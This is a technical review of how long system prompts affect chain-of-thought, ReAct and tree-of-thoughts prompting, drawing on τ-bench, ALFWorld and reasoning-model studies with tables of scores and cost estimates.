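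The type of problem matters too. Only 13 of the 115 problems came from GSM8K, and 91 were questions on reading, common sense or easy science, which often need few written steps. On the GSM8K problems, large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. On the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ, the gap did not shrink. Hakim suggests that those questions require the model to combine several sentences, so cutting the explanation removes useful steps.

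These results are consistent with the losses elsewhere, because the limit left room for reasoning steps. The larger models still wrote a median of 78 tokens, down from 197, and the jar problem needs only three short equations. Hakim also reports lower accuracy in both groups when the prompt asked for the answer alone. A 50-word limit would lower accuracy more on a competition problem that takes a page of algebra.

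### Which rules leave chain-of-thought intact

Most of these experiments used short prompts with only one or two such rules. However, the effect of order comes from how a model generates text, so it should apply in a long prompt as well. For a model that does not reason before its visible reply, the evidence supports this division:

| Rule | Can written steps still inform the answer? |
|---|---|
| Begin with the recommendation | No |
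| JSON with "answer" before "reasoning" | No |
| Only the final answer, or a forced tool call with no field for reasoning | No |
| A word limit | Yes, if the necessary steps fit |
| JSON with "reasoning" before "answer" | Yes, but some smaller models lose accuracy on hard problems |
| Free reasoning followed by JSON | Yes |
| Rules on the notation of the final answer | Yes |

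## Does ReAct help an agent that must follow a long policy?

ReAct has done poorly in the few tests that combine it with a long company policy. When GPT-4o acted as a customer-service agent, its success rate on single attempts was 4 to 9 points lower if it wrote a thought before each action than if it didn't, and the model's built-in tool calling did better than both. But a prompted reasoning step can help under a policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained at least 20 points on airline tasks when it had a place to think and worked examples of what to think about, though most of that gain appeared only when the examples were added.

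### How τ-bench tests an agent

τ-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, resembles a deployed assistant more closely than most tests do. With the shop's or airline's policy in its system prompt, the agent calls tools that look up and change records in a database, and it talks to a customer played by another language model with its own instructions. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. At the end, software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, so a pleasant conversation earns nothing if the agent changed the wrong booking.

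In one airline task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change the flight, the customer wants it to cancel and rebook. The ticket is basic economy, and the policy forbids changing such tickets or canceling them more than 24 hours after booking. The customer booked at 18:00 the day before and it is now 15:00, 21 hours later, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one. To work this out, the agent has to combine the two rules with a record that it sees only after calling a tool.

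A company also needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent trials. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, then:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose two invented agents each attempt two tasks five times:

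| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| Agent B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 40% | 0% |

Agent A's pass^3 is the average of 10 ÷ 10 for the first task and 1 ÷ 10 for the second. The agents have the same average success rate, but only Agent A completes one of the tasks reliably.

### ReAct against acting without thoughts

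Researchers have compared three ways of running the agent. In native function calling, the model produces tool calls in a structured format that it learned in training. In the other two methods, it writes its actions as ordinary text, either with a thought before each action (ReAct) or without thoughts (usually called Act). Only comparing ReAct with Act measures the benefit of the thoughts, because function calling also changes the format.

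Results for GPT-4o come from three places. Yao and colleagues kept a leaderboard for τ-bench. Wizwand's *Tool-use performance on Tau-bench Retail (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists retail runs from September 2024. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, ran each method five times. These are the pass^1 scores, in percent:

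| Domain | Source | Act | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Yao and colleagues | 36.5 | 32.5 | 42.0 |
| Airline | Mishra and colleagues | – | 39.6 | 42.4 |
| Retail | Wizwand | 63.1 | 54.4 | 65.2 |
| Retail | Mishra and colleagues | – | 51.8 | 60.5 |

Adding thoughts lowered the score by 4.0 points on the airline tasks and 8.7 on the retail tasks. In retail, most of the gap between ReAct and function calling came from the thoughts, since writing actions as plain text lowered the score by only 2.1 points.

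The airline gap is too small to count as evidence that ReAct hurts. If the agent attempted each task four times, the gap is 8 conversations out of 200. ReAct was slightly ahead of Act on consistency, with a pass^4 of 16.0% compared with 14.0%, a difference of one task out of 50. The retail gap is larger, but it comes from a secondhand listing of one set of runs.

Mishra and colleagues describe ReAct as better than Act in general, although their main results don't include Act. In the transcripts, they also saw that ReAct agents often called a tool before they had the necessary information, got an error, and only then asked the customer. This makes conversations longer, which they think leads agents to forget parts of the policy. In one retail task, the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had the status "delivered", which the policy requires for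 an exchange.

None of these tests included a short prompt, so they can't show how much a long policy reduces ReAct's benefit. They only suggest that ReAct helped little or not at all with the policy in place.

### What the old scores are worth now

These scores are out of date, and some come from faulty tasks. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University benchmark page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions in the policy. The best agent listed on the page succeeds 58.8% of the time. The faults affect every method, but they make a difference of a few points between two methods even harder to interpret.

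Yao and colleagues now direct users to τ²-bench, a successor that fixes errors in the code and adds a telecom domain. Current models do far better on it. Claude Fable 5 leads a *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* with 80.2%, and Wizwand lists GPT-5.4 at 100% in the telecom domain. Neither ReAct nor any other method can add much on tasks that a model already solves nearly every time.

### Did ReAct's gains come from its examples?

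It would be easy to blame the policy for ReAct's poor results, since the method had added 26 points on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, in its original short prompt. But newer models have also failed to show a consistent benefit on ALFWorld itself. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the earlier critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, by adding the missing comparison with Act. Each prompt had two solved examples. The researchers changed the position of the thoughts in the examples, their content, and how closely the examples resembled the new task. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

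| Model | Act | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | ReAct, both examples from another type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

ReAct's effect relative to Act ranged from −43 points for GPT-4 to +13 for Claude 3 Opus. With no policy in the prompt, two of the four models did worse with thoughts than without them. So the lack of benefit on τ-bench may be due more to the model than to prompt length.

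Bhambri and colleagues argue that the content of the thoughts hardly matters either. In one test, they replaced the guidance in the examples with empty encouragement, such as telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better with the empty thoughts than with the real ones. But the content did seem to matter for Claude 3 Opus, which fell from 56.6% to 30%.

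The examples had a much more consistent effect. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting one somewhere, which share most of their actions. When both examples came from a different type than the new task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the new task involved two objects. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate the examples. The models did much better with six examples, one for each type, which suggests that one closely matching example is enough, even when the others don't match.

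This is good evidence that ReAct depends on its examples, but it doesn't show that the thoughts lose their benefit when the examples are poor. Showing that would require a score for Act with the same mismatched examples. The researchers don't report one, and Act's score may also drop sharply. As with STAR in the InterviewMate prompt, a very low score only sets an upper limit on the benefit, here about 2 to 7 points.

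The output format may also have affected some results. GPT-4o scored zero with every ALFWorld prompt, including Act, because it added explanations that the game could not read as actions. The researchers could have removed these explanations with software but held all models to the same format. The first version of the study also limited each response to 100 tokens, which leaves little room for a long thought. The results on WebShop, the simulated store, are less informative because no model scored above 8% with any prompt.

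A policy prompt usually contains rules rather than solved conversations. If ReAct works mainly by giving the model similar solved examples to copy, adding "write a thought before each action" to such a prompt may do very little.

Examples can also inflate an agent's test score. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed an agent because its file of solved examples contained tasks from the test. Such a score is a poor measure of how well an agent handles requests it has never seen.

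### Planning first or thinking along the way

The ALFWorld experiments also tested planning before acting, by moving all the thoughts to the start of the examples, where they form a general plan such as "find the object, take it, then put it in the right place". Compared with ReAct, this raised the three GPT models' success rates by 11 to 19 points but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by about 7. However, GPT-4's success rate was 30 points higher with no thoughts at all than with planning first.

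Bhambri and colleagues point out that they could move the thoughts only because ALFWorld does not change while the agent works. A customer-service agent, by contrast, doesn't know the ticket class until it looks up the reservation, and the customer may reveal halfway through that there are three passengers instead of one. A plan written at the start would have to include steps such as "check the ticket class, then decide whether to change or cancel", so the agent would still have to reason again once it had the record.

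### A place to think, with and without worked examples

The best evidence that a prompted reasoning step can help under a long policy comes from *The "think" tool* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The tool adds the model's thought to a log, but returns no new information and doesn't change the database. Calling it is therefore much like writing a thought in ReAct, except that the model uses native tool calling and decides when to think.

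Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench in four ways. The baseline had no thinking step. The second version had only the tool. In the third, the system prompt also told the model to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information, and verify that its planned action complied with the policy. This prompt included two worked examples. The fourth version used extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it starts its response, and did not have the tool. The policy was present throughout, so the differences measure the benefit in a long prompt. These are the scores in Anthropic's tables, in percent:

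| Version | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2 | 10.0 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| Think tool | 40.4 | 10.0 | 81.2 | 62.6 |
| Think tool, instructions and examples | 58.4 | 34.0 | – | – |
| Extended thinking | 41.2 | 16.0 | 77.0 | 54.8 |

The text and table in Anthropic's post give different airline figures. In the text, pass^1 rises from 0.370 to 0.570, a gain of 20 points, whereas the table implies a gain of 25.2 points. A copy of the page saved in July 2025 contains both sets of figures, so the copy did not introduce the error. The post doesn't explain the difference. The retail figures agree, and the airline gain is large by either set of figures.

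On the airline tasks, the tool alone added 7.2 points to pass^1 and nothing to pass^5, so the model succeeded more often on average but did not solve more tasks in all five trials. Adding the instructions and examples raised pass^1 by another 18 points and more than tripled pass^5. Anthropic says the improvements lasted up to k = 5. This is true for retail and for the version with examples, but not for the tool alone on airline tasks.

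Reasoning may not be the only cause of that larger gain, because the examples also repeat parts of the policy. One works out baggage fees for three passengers under each membership tier and lists how many gift cards and travel certificates a customer may use. The other covers a cancellation and first checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours. An agent that followed the cancellation example would already have much of the reasoning needed for the San Francisco request.

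Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool, or a plain repetition of the same rules, so the gain could come from the reasoning, from seeing important rules twice, or from the resemblance between the examples and the test tasks. Given Bhambri and colleagues' results, we would expect the last. The cause may not matter much to a developer who only wants a better agent, but it does matter for requests that the examples don't cover.

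The bare tool added less to pass^1 in retail (2.9 points) than in airline (7.2), and Anthropic describes the retail policy as easier to navigate. Anthropic also reports no benefit from the tool when the model had few constraints to follow or needed only a single tool call. These results suggest that a demanding policy may increase the need for reasoning. They don't isolate the effect of prompt length, because the two domains also differ in their tasks and tools, and the retail baseline left less room for improvement.

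Anthropic reports that long or complex instructions about when and how to think worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. So a reasoning instruction can still work in a prompt that also contains a long policy, at least when it lists the checks to make.

On December 15, 2025, Anthropic added a note to the post recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved since its release. In the original test, extended thinking did about as well as the bare tool on single airline attempts and slightly worse than the baseline in retail. The post has no new τ-bench scores to support the change.

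### Bringing the relevant rules back into view

Other researchers have left the agent's own thoughts alone and changed the scaffold, meaning the software that manages the model's inputs and tool calls. Mishra and colleagues built a scaffold called IRMA, which rewrites the input before the agent acts. It adds three things to the customer's latest message:

- a record of the customer's earlier messages
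- a short checklist of the policy rules that apply, written by a second model
- a short list of suitable tools, with a one-line explanation of each

IRMA keeps the full policy in the system prompt but also puts the relevant rules next to the request. Du and colleagues used a similar idea for long inputs, having the model copy out the relevant text before answering. With GPT-4o, IRMA scored 47.2% on the airline tasks, compared with 39.6% for ReAct and 42.4% for function calling. In retail it beat ReAct by 6.5 points but was 2.2 points behind function calling. Its advantage over ReAct was greater for consistency, with a pass^5 of 43% across both domains, about 16 points higher than ReAct's.

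IRMA makes extra model calls, so the comparison with ReAct doesn't control for compute. It also changes several things at once. Still, the results suggest that forgetting or overlooking rules is a large part of the problem, and that repeating the right rules at the right time can help more than asking the agent to think.

In the same study, Mishra and colleagues found that a prompting method can conflict with built-in tool calling. Their FACT prompt has the agent ask the customer for missing information before it calls a tool. FACT needed fewer turns than ReAct, but performance fell by 12% when they combined it with GPT-4o's native function calling. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a reasoning prompt to a working agent is harmless.

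Results for smaller models also depend on whether one attempt or several count. Wizwand's *Tool-use agent evaluation on τ-bench airline* lists April 2026 scores for ReAct and a newer scaffold called FAMA:

| Model | ReAct, one trial | FAMA, one trial | ReAct, all five trials | FAMA, all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30.4% | 26.8% | 14% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4% | 29.2% | 10% | 18% |

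With Qwen3-32B, ReAct scored higher than FAMA on a single run of each task, but FAMA was more consistent over repeated runs. The page labels the scores "Pass@k", which normally means at least one success in k attempts. The scores fall as k rises, which is impossible under that definition, so they must be pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

Some scaffolds have made a much larger difference than thoughts did in any of the GPT-4o tests. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Meta's Thinker framework raised GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks from 68.3% to 82.6%. It raised Llama 3.1 405B's from 49.6% to 81.9% without further training.

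Stronger models may need less of this help. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, added two checks to a ReAct agent. One model reviews each proposed action before the software carries it out, and another records verified facts and decides whether the task is finished. The tasks were research questions and software bugs, with no company policy. The checks raised the single-attempt success rate by 6.5 to 7.0 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 4.2 to 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviewer rejected only about 2% of the actions that Opus proposed. A similar reviewer could check actions against a refund or baggage policy, but the study did not test this.

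## What is known about tree-of-thoughts in long prompts?

Nobody appears to have published a test of tree-of-thoughts (ToT) under a production prompt. The name refers to two methods, and the indirect evidence differs between them. The original method is a program that calls a model many times, which is expensive with a long system prompt because the model has to process it on every call. The other method is a single prompt that tells the model to play several experts. It costs little to add, but in a test of 16 models it usually did worse than answering directly.

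### A search program and a prompt that imitates it

The original search, in which a program keeps track of the branches, can be used for creative writing as well as number puzzles. The survey *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) illustrates it with a task in which four paragraphs must end in given sentences. The model drafts several plans and ranks them, writes several passages from the best plan, and ranks the passages.

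*Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (Hulbert, May 2023) imitates tree-of-thoughts with a prompt alone, without a program. The prompt describes three experts who write one step at a time and share each step with the group. Any expert who notices a mistake leaves. Hulbert tested the prompt on one puzzle, about a ball that falls out of an upturned cup. ChatGPT 3.5 answered incorrectly when given a direct question or a chain-of-thought instruction, but correctly with the three-expert prompt. Hulbert noted that the approach had not been tested extensively and left out parts of the full framework.

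The model writes all three experts' lines in one reply, so an early mistake by one can influence the other two.

### One round of the search

Suppose the program is playing the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. It asks the model for possible next steps and might get back:

```
13 - 9 = 4   (left: 4 4 10)
10 - 4 = 6   (left: 6 9 13)
4 + 9 = 13   (left: 10 13 13)
```

The program then sends each set of remaining numbers back to the model for a rating. The model should rate 4, 4, 10 as "sure", because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. It should also rate 6, 9, 13 as "sure", because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24, and 10, 13, 13 as "impossible". The program keeps the best-rated candidates and starts the next round.

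The simplest way to use this search in a product is to attach the system prompt to every call. But the developer wrote those rules for replies to customers, and most of the calls return text that only the program reads. The rules in this table are invented:

| Call | What the program needs | A rule that could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Eight steps in a fixed notation | "Answer in at most three sentences." |
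| Rate | A verdict of sure, likely or impossible | "Always stay positive." |
| Write the final reply | Text for the customer | Probably none |

Tree-of-thoughts depends on the model's output format even without such rules. When Fricke and colleagues rebuilt the search for GPT-4o, they added a one-line system message to each prompt telling the model to follow the examples exactly. In a production prompt, that line would be surrounded by many others. The search can tolerate a few unreadable ratings because it rates each candidate three times, but if the first proposal is unreadable, it has nothing to extend.

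### What the system prompt adds to the bill

If a search makes 100 calls, each with a 3,000-token system prompt, and the provider charges full price for every token, the system prompt accounts for 300,000 billed input tokens, compared with 3,000 for a single call.

A hundred calls is a realistic estimate for tree-of-thoughts on the Game of 24. With eight proposals per position and five positions kept per round, three rounds need 11 proposal prompts and 88 rating prompts. That makes 99 calls if the service returns all three ratings for each rating prompt in one request, or 275 if each rating needs a separate call.

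*Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) reports that ToT averaged 109.1 calls and 13,900 prompt tokens per puzzle, or about 127 tokens per call. Adding a 3,000-token system prompt to each call would raise the input to about 341,000 tokens per puzzle, nearly 25 times as much. The input for one CoT answer would rise from 421 tokens to 3,421. ToT's input would therefore grow from about 33 times CoT's to about 100 times.

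Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt, and later calls that start with the same text can reuse it. For most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 0.1 times the normal price to reuse it. If the first call stores the system prompt and the other 99 reuse it, the cost in normal-price tokens is:

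3,000 × 1.25 + 99 × 3,000 × 0.1 = 33,450

That is about 11% of the original 300,000. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million input tokens, the system prompt's cost per search falls from 90 cents to 10 cents. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a lower rate of 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which would reduce the total to 18,600 tokens.

However, caching may not narrow the gap between ToT and a single call. In a busy product, the system prompt will usually be in the cache already, so a single call also gets the discount. The system prompt then costs the equivalent of 300 full-price tokens for a single call and 30,000 for the search, still a 100-fold difference. Output tokens aren't discounted. In Sel and colleagues' comparison, the model wrote 5,500 tokens per puzzle, which would cost about 8 cents at Sonnet 4.6 prices, almost as much as the cached system prompt costs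 over the whole search.

Caching changes only the price and the delay. The rules are still in the model's context on every call, so they can interfere just as much as they would without it.

### Reusing results and tuning the search

Fricke and colleagues used a different kind of cache, which stores the model's outputs and reuses them when exactly the same request comes up again. They measured the time and cost of a ToT search on the Game of 24 with GPT-4o:

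| How the program ran | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time, no cache | 782 seconds | 29.6 cents |
| Calls in parallel, no cache | 31 seconds | 29.6 cents |
| Calls in parallel, outputs reused across puzzles | 22 seconds | 16.1 cents |

Running calls in parallel should help in a product too, although 22 seconds is still a long wait in a chat. The saving from reused outputs is less likely to carry over, because different puzzles often leave the same numbers but customers seldom send identical requests. The cache saved nothing on a task of sorting lists of 128 numbers.

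Fricke and colleagues also tuned the search by trying 25 combinations of settings. The best combination solved 66 of 100 puzzles, up from 63, and reduced the cost per puzzle without caching by 15%. It proposed 11 steps at a time instead of 8 and kept fewer candidates after the second round. Finding it cost $154 with a cache and would have cost about $1,224 without one.

These settings suit prompts with almost no rules. A production prompt could change how many good steps the model proposes or how reliably it rates them, so a developer might have to retune the search. If every call includes the system prompt, any edit to it would also make the stored outputs out of date.

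### Keeping the rules out of the search

A developer can avoid most of the extra processing by running the search with short prompts and adding the system prompt only to the call that writes the reply. The model then processes 3,000 tokens of rules once instead of 100 times, and the search runs under much the same conditions as in the original experiments. Nobody seems to have tested this design with ToT. But Fan and, separately, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to a required format by letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. This suggests that the design can work for rules on presentation.

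Running the search without the system prompt works less well when a rule affects which solution is right. In one τ-bench example, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. A search run without the airline's policy may well rank changing the flight above canceling and rebooking, because a change takes fewer steps. If the program discards the second option, the final call is left with only a change that the policy forbids, and the agent would refuse a request that it could have met.

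The program could pass several surviving candidates to the final call, but this helps only if at least one of them is permitted. It is safer to put the few rules that limit the solution into the rating prompt. Two ticket rules of 25 tokens each would add 5,000 tokens over 100 calls instead of 300,000. A person still has to pick those rules, or a model can, as in Mishra and colleagues' IRMA, and missing an exception would cause the same error again.

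Whether an instruction affects the solution or only its presentation also depends on the task. A word limit hardly affects which flight to book, but it could change which plan is best in the creative writing task.

### Writing the search out in one reply

Sel and colleagues fit a more genuine search into a single call. Their prompt contains five solved puzzles that show the whole search, including the dead ends, for the model to imitate. With GPT-4, this solved 71% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, while ToT solved 69% in the same comparison. The single call used 5,450 prompt tokens, and a 3,000-token system prompt would raise that to only 8,450.

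The method needs long outputs, though. The model produced about 1,000 tokens per puzzle on average, and in 9% of the puzzles it reached the output limit before finding a solution. An instruction such as "answer in at most three sentences" would prevent this kind of search unless the model could reason elsewhere first.

It also relies on examples of the same kind of puzzle. Sel and colleagues tried a version without examples, which told the model to propose three strategies, develop them and choose the best. A developer might write something similar in a system prompt. On 100 questions from GSM8K, this version scored 89%, compared with 86% for CoT. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning about facts, it scored 84%, compared with 82% for CoT. Differences of two or three questions could easily be chance. Even if they are real, there is little benefit to keep when the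 prompt is longer.

### When reasoning did worse than answering directly

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the three-experts prompt in *The Curse of CoT*. They compared it with direct answers, CoT and a single-prompt version of ReAct, using 16 models and 8,594 problems from nine datasets. In each problem, the model gets a few inputs with their outputs and must infer the output for a new input. For example, [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73], because the hidden rule keeps whatever follows the first zero. Other problems use grids of symbols or translations into an invented language.

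Direct answers were more accurate than CoT by 5.1 points on average, than ReAct by 8.0 and than ToT by 9.6. These are the average scores on four of the datasets, in percent:

| Dataset | Direct | CoT | ReAct | ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN (commands into action sequences) | 62.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| List Function (lists of numbers) | 44.6 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 31.6 |
| 1D-ARC (rows of symbols) | 41.3 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
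| RAVEN (symbol puzzles) | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which gained 8 points from ToT on one of the translation sets. Some of the largest losses may come from formatting, because the model had to put its whole discussion in one JSON field and the answer in another. Mistral Small 3 scored 47.5% on 1D-ARC with direct answers and exactly 0% with ReAct, which looks more like unreadable output than poor reasoning.

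The results provide little evidence about the original methods, because no program stored or rated branches, and in the ReAct prompt the model wrote its own "observations" instead of receiving them from a tool.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the distance between the examples and the answer, since CoT puts a few hundred tokens of reasoning between them. To test this, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering, either one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. They also moved the model's own reasoning in front of the examples, with its conclusion removed, and asked for a direct answer. This recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

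Distance can't be the only cause, because on two of the datasets the irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when it was longer. The models often stated the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, another translation set, they inferred and applied the rules correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet CoT gave the right answer in 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models pick up some patterns they can't put into words, and that a wrong explanation then interferes with their answers.

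### Why examples are only a partial stand-in for rules

A production prompt also puts material the model needs ahead of its reasoning, so distance could matter there too. The gap between direct answers and CoT widened on two datasets as the number of examples rose from 3 to 15. This doesn't establish that longer prompts make reasoning less useful, because the extra examples also gave the models more evidence about the hidden rule, and the models may have used that evidence better when answering directly.

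The larger difference is that a system prompt usually states its rules. A model doesn't have to infer that customers can't change a basic economy ticket, and it can repeat that rule in its reasoning, which shortens the distance between the rule and the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when given the correct rule to apply than when they had to infer it, on both datasets used for this comparison. This suggests that reasoning should do less harm with written policies than with unexplained examples.

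The comparison is closer for prompts that convey a tone or format only through sample replies, as some agent prompts do. Developers of such prompts have more reason to worry that written reasoning will make the model imitate the samples less closely.

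## Do models trained to reason make the problem disappear?

Models trained to reason avoid part of the problem. They work through a question before the visible reply starts, so a rule about the reply's order or length doesn't necessarily cut off the reasoning, and telling them to think step by step adds almost nothing. But other text in the prompt can still make them reason less and get more answers wrong. Researchers have shown this with irrelevant passages and false statements, but not yet with a system prompt full of rules.

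### Reasoning before the visible reply

A reasoning model first writes a trace, a long stretch of working that the software usually hides or summarizes, and then writes the reply. Suppose a prompt demands the answer first and an explanation afterwards. If q is the question, t the trace, a the answer and r the explanation, then:

p(t, a, r | q) = p(t | q) × p(a | q, t) × p(r | q, t, a)

The trace comes before the answer and can affect it, though the explanation still comes too late to do so. In the jar problem, the model can work out 23 in its trace and then put it in the first field of the JSON object. Jo's trials of STAR all ran with thinking off, so the model had no trace to use.

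This helps only if the model doesn't also apply the rules for the reply to its trace. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonIF* that format instructions have little effect on traces, even when the instructions are explicitly about them. The researchers gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction to use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write JSON, use only capitals or avoid commas. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction was about the reply and 15.6% when it was about the trace. No model ever wrote its trace in JSON or capitals, although DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

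A rule such as "answer in at most three sentences" therefore probably does little damage to the trace. For the same reason, a framework such as STAR may not change how the model reasons, since the model could solve the problem in its own way and then arrange the reply in STAR's four steps. This is a guess, because Kwon and colleagues tested rules about form, not methods of reasoning. They also left out closed models such as Claude, whose services did not provide the full traces.

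### What a chain-of-thought instruction still adds

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They reported separate results for eight models run without built-in reasoning, such as Llama 3.3 70B, and four run with it, such as GPT-OSS-120B. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Prompt | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
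|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.3 | 70.8 |
| "Let me think step by step" | 52.7 | 70.7 |
| Make a plan, then solve | 52.9 | 70.3 |
| Write similar solved problems first | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| Write a background document first | 47.2 | 67.9 |

The CoT instruction added 4.4 points in the first group and nothing measurable in the second. The groups contain different models, so built-in reasoning may not explain the whole difference. An unnecessary step can also hurt. Having the model write its own background document lowered accuracy by 3 points in the second group.

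Turning on a model's built-in reasoning can matter much more than the wording of the prompt. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added just 0.5 to 2.1 points for four models, which on average used no more than a fifth of the higher limit.

The benefit of CoT had already shrunk in some models that write their steps in the visible reply. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on GSM8K. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for math, rose only from 83.8% to 86.1%. One problem about mixing drinks shows why. Given only the question, Mathstral wrote out the steps and correctly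 answered 15 liters. Llama, given the same prompt, opened with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16.

Solved examples, the original form of CoT, lowered Mathstral's scores. Its best score with examples from GSM8K was 74.2%, almost 10 points lower than with the question alone. With examples Mathstral had written itself, the score was 83.6%. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already reasons well. Developers who put handwritten solutions in a system prompt may have the same problem.

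### When the model reasons without the instruction

Reasoning may still be useful when CoT shows only a small benefit, because the model may have reasoned in the baseline too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models did this. The study measured the benefit of CoT against two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. For a forced answer, the software also wrote the opening of the answer into the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

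The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition math problems, CoT added 2.7 points to its requested answers and 16.0 to its forced ones. When Qwen4-Max was supposed to give only the answer, it wrote more than 16 tokens 79% of the time. If w is the share of these long answers, and they are about as accurate as answers with CoT, then:

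benefit over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × benefit over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The smaller figure is the better guide to whether deleting "think step by step" would hurt, because the model could still write out its steps. The larger figure is closer to what the product would lose if its format left no room for those steps.

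Sample replies can also stop a model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues added five solved GSM8K problems to the prompt, showing only their final answers. Across 29 open-weight models, the average share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The same examples raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.9 points, so the loss probably came from the missing reasoning steps. Short sample replies in a production prompt could have the same effect, and an explicit instruction to reason might then be useful again.

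Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers. Researchers can still ask such a model for the answer alone, but it may reason anyway. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of prompts with and without a CoT instruction for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### The same problem with other text around it

Built-in reasoning can itself change when the prompt contains unrelated text. Rodionov and colleagues, whose Shakespeare test on easier math problems came up earlier, gave five reasoning models harder problems in four settings:

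- the problem alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labeled as old data
- after an earlier turn in which the model solved an unrelated problem
- as one of two independent problems in the same message

The first table shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets. The length is per problem in the two-problem setting.

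| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After an earlier turn | One of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | 82.1 (6,939) | 83.8 (4,722) | 83.6 (7,279) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | 82.6 (2,047) | 78.5 (1,353) | 79.8 (2,219) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | 57.6 (3,711) | 72.5 (4,476) | 64.0 (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 (12,927) | 89.6 (10,922) | 88.7 (3,334) | 89.4 (7,918) |
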